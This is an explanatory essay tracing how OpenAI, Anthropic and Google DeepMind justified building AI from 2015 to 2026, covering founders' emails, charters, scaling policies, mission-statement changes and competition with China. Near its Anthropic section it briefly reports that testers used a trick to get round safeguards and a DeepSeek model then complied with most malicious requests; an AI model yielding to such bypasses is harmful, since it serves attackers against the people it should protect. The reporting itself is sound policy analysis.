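On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk in a private email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

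Altman's first premise was that somebody would build the technology regardless, which Edward Teller had also believed about the Super in 1945. No change in the market could invalidate that premise. Altman's second premise concerned a particular threat from Google, which would fade if other companies caught up.

Musk was more frightened than Altman. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, which Google had bought, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, was more interested in curing diseases and making scientific discoveries. DeepMind was a real competitor, but the dictatorial intentions the founders saw in Hassabis were partly their own interpretation.

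OpenAI's founders left Google out of the public announcement of December 2015. Altman's draft said that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few", and the published version called for it to be as widely and evenly distributed as possible. Musk reminded him that the whole point of the release was to attract talented researchers, many of whom worked at Google. The public reason was a more general form of the private one, and it was easier to keep because it would still apply if the threat came from someone other than Google.

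OpenAI also gave openness as a reason in public but qualified it in private. In January 2016 a critic warned Musk that giving away AI research might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied to his colleagues that it would be fine not to share the science later, although sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". This was not much of a secret, since two months later Greg Brockman, another founder, proposed telling *Wired* that the company might hold back a dangerous technology.

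### An "AGI dictatorship"

By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed far more computing power. In July, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should increase its cluster from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI had been founded to prevent one company from dominating AI, but it was now planning to dominate AI hardware, where Google was well ahead at the time.

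In the same month, Musk forwarded a newspaper article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote. "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman agreed, and outlined a path from a nonprofit to a for-profit company in 2018 and then, at some unknown date, to a government project. Musk worried that China would steal OpenAI's work, not that it would develop the technology first. He also called this "another reason", and both men already favoured a for-profit structure.

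The negotiations over that structure broke down because Musk wanted control. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his concern that Hassabis might create one, and concluded that it would be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could do the same. Musk was their largest donor, and they risked losing his money by raising this objection, which is good evidence that their fear of Google was sincere.

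The same email contains evidence of other motives. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years "drive our decisions", and that this was why they had failed to press Musk about control. They asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive, since his stated reasons had changed, and whether AGI was really his main motivation. OpenAI (2024) published the email in December 2024, in a post where it argued that Musk had himself wanted a for-profit company. The company also wrote there that it was "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI", which had no obvious bearing on who should have controlled OpenAI in 2017.

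### A promise to stop competing

In January 2018 Brockman told Musk in a private email that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground". He argued that to keep it, OpenAI should try to remain a nonprofit, work harder on safety and make clear that it would not destroy the world in a close race. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He was writing to a fellow founder who was about to leave, and he presented safety as a reason to lose a race if necessary, so calling the moral high ground a tool seems less cynical than it sounds.

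OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, committed the company to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

The promise went further than the 2015 announcement because it meant OpenAI did not have to build AGI itself. But it had large gaps. OpenAI would decide whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to AGI. A project in an authoritarian country would presumably not share those values, so the clause never obliged OpenAI to give way to a Chinese project. It best fits a competitor such as Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021.

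OpenAI has not withdrawn the clause, which was still on its website in mid-2026. When OpenAI restructured, it signed an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) that requires the new for-profit company to publish the Charter and describes the Charter as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. But the agreement includes no procedure for deciding when the clause applies, and OpenAI still competes with Anthropic and Google.

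OpenAI's newer statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), omits the clause. In it, Altman wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader than the clause in one respect, because it could apply when OpenAI is ahead, but it is much weaker because it contains no promise to stop competing and sets no trigger for collaboration. The German technology site heise online compared the two documents in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) and found the newer one more political and more concerned with the present.

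### Capital and gradual release

OpenAI began publicly citing its need for money as a reason in 2019, while it was still behind Google. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk persuaded them to announce $1 billion, but OpenAI says the nonprofit received less than $45 million from him and just over $90 million from other donors. In December 2018, Musk said OpenAI had zero chance of being relevant without a dramatic change and told it to raise billions a year "or forget it". Three months later, OpenAI announced a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns.

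OpenAI needed capital to do its work, and its original reason for the work still applied, but the money came with conditions. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI said the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that this would mean "changing our focus". It preferred to license its technology. The programmer Willison (2026) found this passage while tracing a clause in the Microsoft contract that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. That clause appeared to end in April 2026, long after OpenAI had built a product, ChatGPT.

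ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and left Google trying to catch up. OpenAI then relied more on another reason, which it calls iterative deployment. It argues that releasing systems one step at a time lets society understand and adapt to each before the next arrives. Altman traces the idea to GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 because it was nervous about the effects. In 2026 he called this "a misplaced worry" that still led the company to one of its most important discoveries.

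Iterative deployment is a reason to release a model that already exists. It supports building the next one only if powerful AI is coming anyway, which was Altman's first premise in 2015. It also depends on releases being far enough apart for people to adapt, and a company in a close commercial race does not fully control their timing.

### The argument from accumulated computing power

In February 2023, Altman wrote in a public essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that many people at OpenAI thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive early and then improve slowly. If AGI arrived later, the world would have more chips that AI developers could suddenly put to use, an unused capacity that researchers call a compute overhang. If AGI arrived early, this overhang would be smaller, so progress after AGI would be more gradual and people would have more time to solve safety problems.

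A simple model shows how the argument works. Suppose the supply of computing power multiplies by g each year, and developers who have been using all of it stop for t years. When they resume, the jump is

g^t

If supply doubles every year, a three-year pause produces an eightfold jump (2³ = 8). The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on chip production not slowing down when AI developers stop buying.

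That assumption was more reasonable when developers bought a small share of the world's chips. In 2017 Sutskever expected deep learning hardware to become ten times faster each year for four or five years, whatever OpenAI did. Since then OpenAI has become one of the companies driving that growth. In January 2025 it and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment by campaigners, OpenAI also signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the California agreement. Sutskever had thought the hardware for AGI might cost half as much.

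Building data centres can be consistent with the 2023 argument, because chips in constant use are not an overhang and OpenAI could say that it fills its capacity as fast as it adds it. But by the same argument, the build-out makes any later pause more dangerous. If it raises g from 2 to 4, the jump after three years becomes 4³ = 64 times. A developer that expands the supply and then warns against unused capacity accumulating is warning partly about a risk that its own investment increased.

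Altman defended the spending in *Our principles* without mentioning the overhang. He accepted that buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue looked weird, and explained it by the company's belief in "universal prosperity", which requires cheap AI for everyone. Cheap access is a coherent reason to build data centres, but it favours more computing power, while the 2023 argument worked best if there was less.

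### Democracies, China and DeepSeek

Altman's main public statement on geopolitics was an article in *The Washington Post* in July 2024. He argued that only two futures were possible, one in which the United States and its allies lead AI and spread its benefits, and one in which authoritarian governments use it to entrench their power. He called for better security, more data centres and power plants, rules on exporting chips and AI systems, and new international institutions.

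In March 2025 OpenAI responded to a US government request for ideas on AI policy. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong reasoning model two months earlier, and OpenAI cited it as evidence that the American lead was narrowing. OpenAI described DeepSeek as subsidised and controlled by the Chinese state, and warned that Beijing could force the company to manipulate its models. It also asked Washington to protect its right to train on copyrighted material and to shield AI companies from differing state laws. OpenAI would have had commercial reasons to want both even without DeepSeek, so the submission is weak evidence of why it was building AI.

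The emails show that Musk and Brockman were already worried about China in 2017, so OpenAI did not invent the threat later. But a Chinese model that anyone can download is an odd threat to put in Google's place. By publishing its model's weights, the numbers that make it work, DeepSeek spread the technology more widely than OpenAI did with its own leading models. Someone who feared only a monopoly might have welcomed that, so the objection to DeepSeek has to rest on state control or safety.

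OpenAI's later statements were milder. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) described the safety of the most advanced models as a national security issue and gave democracies an essential role, but did not name China. In July a spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances in downloadable models "are not an argument against openness" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*). OpenAI did warn against distillation, or training one company's model on the output of another's. American officials accused Chinese developers of doing this.

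On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman described AI development through three "lenses": commercial, national and human. They wrote that competition between companies helps prevent a concentration of power, and that countries increasingly see the most capable systems as vital. Their core belief was that people should stay in control, which they called "both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits" on superintelligence. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wanted developers to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

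These limits are in tension with the 2023 essay. Holding capability down while data centres keep growing would create the kind of overhang Altman had warned about, unless the extra chips were running models for users. Still, the proposal is evidence that not every new reason OpenAI gives is a reason to go faster.

### How "safely" left the mission statement

American nonprofits have to describe their mission in their tax returns. In *OpenAI Quietly Removes "Safely" From Its Mission*, Alnoor Ebrahim (2026), a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, pointed out a change in OpenAI's return for 2024, which became public in November 2025. The company used to aim for AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the new return, the mission was only to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Ebrahim concluded that OpenAI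 was putting profits ahead of the safety of its products.

In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) reviewed all nine returns for *Fortune*. She lists six versions of the statement, which makes five changes, not six. She also wrote that every earlier return contained the word "safely", but her list shows it only in 2022 and 2023. Before that, OpenAI wrote of building or deploying "safe" AI.

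| Tax years | What OpenAI wrote about safety | Free of the need for financial return? |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2020 | It wants to help build "safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2021 | It will develop and deploy "safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2022 and 2023 | As in 2021, and AI should "safely" benefit humanity | Yes |
| 2024 | Nothing | Not mentioned |

OpenAI did drop safety from the mission statement in its tax returns, but the wording is a poor guide to when its priorities changed. The company continued to describe itself as free from the need for financial return for four tax years after it created a for-profit arm in 2019. It had also used almost the same sentence as the short 2024 version in its Charter six years earlier, followed by separate commitments on safety. Before the 2024 return became public, the company said in its restructuring announcement that its words and approach had changed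 "to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, joked that OpenAI could now start focusing on financial returns.

A mission statement matters most if someone can enforce it. Ebrahim argued that boards would be hard to hold accountable for safety when neither the nonprofit's mission nor the company's mentions it. The California agreement partly addresses this problem. On safety and security, the for-profit's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, and a committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model. The word "safely" on a tax return probably never bound the company as these terms do. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the state's attorney general said that the terms ensured "safety will be prioritized".

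How well the terms work depends on the people applying them. The nonprofit's share of the company fell to 26 percent, but it kept the sole power to appoint the directors, so Gioino was wrong to write that it had given up 74 percent of control. *OpenAI Report Card* raises the stronger objection that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the for-profit's board. It adds that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years. Closing a team is better evidence of a company's priorities than a missing adverb, although a company can also move the staff and keep the work going.

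The remaining sentence is not very informative, since most of OpenAI's competitors say something similar. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares it with statements from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which also promise to benefit humanity.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. He accused OpenAI and Microsoft of in effect stealing a charity. According to DW, he wanted OpenAI to return to nonprofit status, Altman and Brockman to be removed, and about $150 billion in damages to go to OpenAI's nonprofit. He also owned a competitor, xAI, so he was not a neutral defender of the original mission.

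Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports. Musk made the same point more bluntly in the emails. Altman also described how his colleagues asked Musk in 2017 what would happen to his control of the company if he died. He recalled Musk answering that perhaps it should pass to his children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The story fits the fear of an "AGI dictatorship", but Altman told it nine years later as a defendant, and the email of September 2017 is better evidence.

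Brockman acknowledged that he had agreed with the original promise to work free from the need for financial returns, and that his stake in the for-profit arm might be worth more than $20 billion, perhaps nearly $30 billion. That stake gives him a strong interest in believing that the mission requires the company to carry on, though it does not show that he was insincere in 2015, when nobody could have counted on such a fortune.

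The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman after three weeks, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The jurors did not have to decide whether OpenAI's reasons for building AI were good. When Musk kept returning to the danger of human extinction, the judge ruled that the subject was outside the scope of the case.

### OpenAI's case for continuity

OpenAI says its purpose has stayed the same while its methods have changed. The main texts, read in date order, give that claim some support.

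| Date | Text | Status | Danger it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Altman's email to Musk | Private | Google building AI first |
| December 2015 | Founding announcement | Public | AI in too few hands |
| September 2017 | Sutskever and Brockman's email | Private | A dictatorship under Hassabis or Musk |
| April 2018 | Charter | Public, and since 2025 OpenAI has had to publish it | A race that leaves no time for safety |
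| February 2023 | *Planning for AGI and beyond* | Public | A sudden jump in capability |
| July 2024 | Altman's newspaper article | Public | Authoritarian governments |
| March 2025 | Submission to the US government | Public | China and DeepSeek |
| November 2025 | Tax return for 2024 | Legally required | None |
| April 2026 | *Our principles* | Public | A few companies controlling superintelligence |
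| November 2026 | *People must remain in control of the future* | Public | People losing control |

The fear that AI will give someone too much power appears in most of the table. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) still argued against AI "whose benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few", close to the words of Altman's 2015 draft. This concern has been consistent over eleven years, in private as well as in public, which makes it hard to dismiss as public relations.

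But the proposed remedy has changed from a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world in 2015 to a company that sells access to as many people as possible in 2026. The Decoder pointed out that Altman, in his principles, contrasts control by a few companies with control by the people and leaves out a market with many competing providers. OpenAI can therefore remain one of the few companies and still present itself as the remedy. Seven months later, Altman and Brockman credited competition with preventing a concentration of power, which partly answers the objection.

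OpenAI made a further claim to continuity in October 2026, when it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* groups the guidance under five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the versions line by line and, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), found the new one similar to the old in both philosophy and practice. That is good evidence of steady views about how a model should treat its users, but it has little bearing on why OpenAI should be the one to build it, the question Altman put to Musk in 2015.

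## Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's stated reasons, 2010 to 2026

Anthropic's founders included Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research. They thought AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution had, and they were not confident that this would go well. Google DeepMind is older than both OpenAI and Anthropic, and its founders were driven more by scientific ambition than by fear of a rival. Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now argue that democracies should lead in AI, and each has withdrawn a promise about what it would not do.

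### Why a company that fears AI builds it

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives research as a major reason the company exists. Anthropic argued that some of the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so nobody could study them in small models. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to correct its own answers by following written principles. Researchers need to see how well such methods work as models grow. And if large models are very dangerous, proving it will probably require experiments on them.

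These are good reasons to study frontier models, but safety researchers do not have to build and sell models to study them. A university with access to a company's model could do much of the same work. Anthropic answered that the world also needed an organisation able to put new safety research into real systems quickly.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic's Claude models should behave and is used to train them, puts the argument more bluntly. It calls Anthropic's strategy "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. It adds that commercial success pays for the research and gives Anthropic more influence over policy and "industry norms". Altman gave Musk the same first premise, that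 powerful AI will be built anyway, in 2015.

In 2023 Anthropic acknowledged that its bet could fail by making AI arrive sooner, and gave an example of its own restraint. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and had used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic probably gave up an early lead with the public by waiting, which is good evidence that the worry about acceleration influenced what the company did. But it began to release Claude once other public models had come closer to it, and a company that follows this rule holds back only until its rivals catch up.

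Competition was part of Anthropic's case from the start. In the same text, Anthropic warned that rapid progress might set off races in which companies or nations, which it did not name, deployed AI they could not trust. It also set out in advance when the work ought to stop. If safety turned out to be essentially unsolvable, Anthropic's role would be to "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent dangerous AI. This condition would be hard to check because, as Anthropic itself warned, the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems existed.

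### A lead for democracies

Amodei gave the international race a larger part in his October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. Most of the essay is about the good that AI could do. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* summarises it as a vision of a century's scientific progress in about a decade, and perhaps lasting dominance for Western democracies. Amodei proposed a strategy he called an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply of AI chips, build quickly and keep the chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that cooperated.

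The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy was against America's security interests, regardless of one's politics. He argued that nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people, so the country that won the race would lose control along with everyone else. Anthropic could not easily dismiss this objection, because it had written in 2023 that no one yet knew how to make very powerful AI reliably behave well.

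In January 2025 Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the Chinese company's success had not weakened the case for keeping advanced chips from China. He estimated that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older, with perhaps a third to a half as many chips as the major American developers. He expected AI that was better than almost everyone at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and thought it would need millions of chips. If China could get that many, it might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. Otherwise, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI.

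Amodei had called for tighter controls a few weeks before he wrote this, so the alarm over DeepSeek did not create his position. Controls on Chinese developers also help Anthropic commercially. But Amodei said in February 2026 that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If so, that suggests he believed the reason he gave.

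By January 2026, Amodei was also using China to support Anthropic's founding premise that powerful AI is coming regardless. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that month, he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. His list of those who might use AI to seize power puts the Chinese Communist Party first, democratic governments second and AI companies further down.

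Amodei kept the original reason. AI that acts against human interests is the first danger in the essay, and he admitted a "genuine tension" between taking time to make AI safe and staying ahead of authoritarian countries. To resolve this, he proposed denying China chips and chip-making equipment, which would give democracies a lead of a few years. They could use part of that time to build AI more carefully.

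Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a company paper on competition with China, puts the American lead at several months or more and argues for one of 12 to 24 months. The size of the lead matters for Amodei's plan because a developer that added three months of safety work to each new model would, if nothing else changed, use up a six-month lead in two models and an 18-month lead in six. The paper also argues that a close race would make companies release models sooner and governments less willing to regulate. It says that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results in 2025. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

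A lead over China does not slow the race among American companies, so a developer that used the lead to spend more time on safety would fall behind its American competitors unless they did the same. To address this, Amodei proposed a common legal framework for companies in the democracies. His case for the lead therefore depends on laws that mostly did not exist when he wrote.

The fear of badly built AI remains, so competition with China is an additional reason for Anthropic rather than a replacement. Studying dangerous models only requires Anthropic to be near the frontier, but keeping the democracies ahead of China requires somebody to keep moving the frontier forward.

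### What the Responsible Scaling Policy promised

Anthropic's limits on its own work changed more abruptly than its reasons for doing that work. In September 2023, it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The policy concerned catastrophic risks, such as a model directly causing thousands of deaths that would not have happened without it. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels and required stronger security and better safeguards against misuse for more dangerous models.

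Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* summarised the company's central promise, which was to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could build them faster than it could meet the safety requirements for their level. The company said it was adopting these rules "unilaterally".

The promise had exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as reckless AI development by a rogue state. In October 2024 it added a broader exception in a footnote. If another leading developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its contribution to the total risk would then be small. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

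Other developers wrote similar policies, as Anthropic had hoped. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, such frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is the best evidence for the founding argument's claim that Anthropic could set standards others would copy.

### What version 3 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. For the most dangerous models, it recommended that every developer make a strong argument that no user, thief or employee could use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally". Instead it offered public safety goals, on which it would grade itself,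 and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

Anthropic still promises to delay such models in some circumstances, but those circumstances now depend on its competitors. The last row of the table follows from the other three rows and is not stated in the policy.

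| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match their safety or do better, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
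| Several developers are close and at least one is careless | Nothing about delay |

The first promise has nearly the opposite trigger to the one in OpenAI's Charter, which applies when a safety-minded rival is ahead.

Anthropic's own account of the industry makes the situation in the last row the most likely. The first promise applies only if Anthropic is clearly ahead of OpenAI and Google as well as China. A single careless Chinese developer with a highly capable model would be enough to cancel the second. In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but it had always been free to do so. The 2023 promise was valuable because it restricted Anthropic's freedom to continue.

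Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, told *TIME* that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

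A small example shows how this argument works. Suppose that five companies each bring the world a benefit of 3 by building a dangerous model, and that together they create an expected harm of 20. If one of them stops, its customers move to the other four, and the harm falls by only 1. The world then loses a benefit of 3 to avoid a harm of 1, so each company can truthfully say that stopping alone would make things worse. But the total when all five continue is

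5 × 3 − 20 = −5

and the world would be better off if they all stopped. The figures are illustrative. In terms of the simple rule, Anthropic now counts only the h that it adds itself. When it relies on such a comparison, it has to say so in its risk report and get explicit approval from its board and from a separate trust that is meant to hold the company to its mission.

The argument depends on how little the harm would fall if one company stopped. The reduction could be larger than the example assumes. Anthropic says in its own paper on China that Chinese developers stay close behind partly by distilling American models. If so, a pause by a leading American developer would also slow some of its followers. A pause might also persuade governments that the danger was real.

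### Did Anthropic break its word?

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some well-informed outsiders concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. They reasoned that if even Anthropic would not bind itself, no other company would.

Anthropic had said from the start that the policy would evolve, and it published the new version. It had also learned that detailed rules written in advance can be poor. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that unimportant requirements could easily take up 95 percent of the compliance effort while serious risks went unlisted. That justifies rewriting the list of safeguards, but not giving up the promise to stop when the safeguards are inadequate.

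The argument about competitors does address that promise, but Anthropic already knew about the competition when it made the commitment, having warned about races six months earlier, in March 2023. It may have learned since then how little help to expect from governments. In January 2026 Amodei complained that American policymakers had largely rejected both tighter chip controls and modest regulation. If Anthropic had expected laws to bind its competitors before the promise became hard to keep, it had a new and relevant reason to reconsider. The critics can still reply that a promise to stop matters most when it is hard to keep.

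Anthropic loosened the policy because of what it expected competitors to do. This was not rationale substitution, because the policy was a limit on the program rather than a reason for it, and no threat had disappeared. Anthropic thinks the dangers it described in 2023 have come closer.

### Limits that Anthropic kept

Two days after the new policy took effect, Amodei publicly refused to give the US military unrestricted use of Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government would not accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, in effect blacklisting it.

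Anthropic challenged the designation in court under two laws. In March 2026 a federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction against the government, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

If competition with China had become Anthropic's overriding reason, the company would have had little cause to fight the Pentagon over these limits. Amodei had also stated his position in January, before it had any consequences for him, writing that democracies should use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He called domestic mass surveillance a red line. He was less absolute about autonomous weapons, which he thought had legitimate uses in defending democracies but were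 too dangerous to rush into service.

Anthropic has been willing to supply military AI, so its refusal does not show that it opposes it. Refusing the Pentagon may also have helped the company with recruits and some customers. But Anthropic could not have counted on that to make up for a government blacklisting, and the refusal is stronger evidence of its motives than an essay would be.

In April 2026 Anthropic also limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into attacks. Anthropic says it gave the model only to selected partners, and that the model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. This time, much as in 2022, Anthropic held back a model that was ahead of its competitors'.

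By June, Amodei was calling for a law that would restrict Anthropic too. Until then the company had mostly supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei now wanted qualified outsiders to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed, as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

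Such a law would restore part of what Anthropic had given up in February and apply it to other developers too. This fits the company's explanation that it objected only to stopping while others continued. A large developer can also afford tests that might burden a smaller one, although the threshold would exempt companies that build less powerful models. The proposal's main gap is that American law cannot bind developers in China, so Amodei also proposed tighter chip controls and a coalition of democracies with shared safety standards.

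### Google DeepMind and the weapons pledge

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, beginning with problems in science. Legg was already worried about the dangers of AI, and in 2011 he named it as his number one risk for the century. But the founders did not cite a competitor to justify the company, though DeepMind later became the competitor that OpenAI's founders feared.

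When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders reportedly obtained a promise that Google would not use their technology for military purposes. In 2024, *TIME* described the promise as also covering surveillance. The agreement is not public, so the promise's exact wording and intended duration are unclear.

Google made its own public commitment in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse drone footage. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI Principles listing applications Google would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Pichai said Google would continue to work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. A month later, DeepMind and its three founders signed a separate pledge not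 to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons.

In February 2025 Google replaced the principles with a version without such a list. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, introduced it in a blog post. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". They also wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to build AI that supported national security. The new principles still commit Google to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but they do not rule out weapons.

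The reason Hassabis and Manyika gave explains only part of the change. A company that wants democracies to lead might well help them build weapons. It is harder to see why it would also drop a promise against surveillance that violates international norms, since avoiding such surveillance is supposed to be part of what distinguishes democracies. Amodei also believes democracies should lead, but he reaches the opposite conclusion about surveillance, at least within democracies.

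Google also had commercial reasons. In 2022 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion, and Google's ban on weapons made it a more awkward supplier than its competitors. Both the contract and the competition with China predated 2025. China had announced its plan to lead the world in AI a year before Pichai wrote the original principles. The competition had become closer since then, so Google may have sincerely revised its view, but the blog post did not explain what had changed about weapons in particular.

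DeepMind's scientific purpose has lasted. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AI that predicts the structures of proteins, the sort of problem he founded the company to solve. As with Anthropic, competition between countries has become a further reason alongside the original one. Semafor reports that Hassabis, like Amodei, has suggested that no single company can slow AI down without regulation.

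The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, and in July 2026 it found that four developers had weakened or removed commitments to pause. The institute, which Tegmark co-founded, campaigns for limits on AI and so has a stake in the result, but changes like Anthropic's are easy to confirm by comparing the old and new policies. The count leaves out developers that never promised to pause.

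## Arguments for and against seeing the same pattern in AI

AI developers have justified their work by citing three threats: Google might control the technology alone, careless competitors might build it unsafely, or China might take the lead. Only the first threat has plausibly disappeared. OpenAI initially cited the first and Anthropic the second, while DeepMind's founders named no rival. No single company simply replaced one rival with another, though the industry can seem to have done so when a reader compares Altman's 2015 email about Google with Anthropic's recent papers on China.

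### Five questions and three threats

OpenAI comes closest to repeating the pattern. Its founders named Google as the threat, and by early 2023 its leaders must have noticed that Google no longer dominated AI, since their own ChatGPT had changed that. But no single discovery showed that the threat had passed, as the Strasbourg papers nearly did for the German bomb, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have asked whether to continue.

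A monopoly could still arise under a different owner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build its own successors. A company that got far enough ahead by using AI to build better AI might be impossible to catch. OpenAI and Anthropic are now among the handful of companies and governments that could end up controlling the technology. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued in July that making AI widely available would guard against such control, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*.

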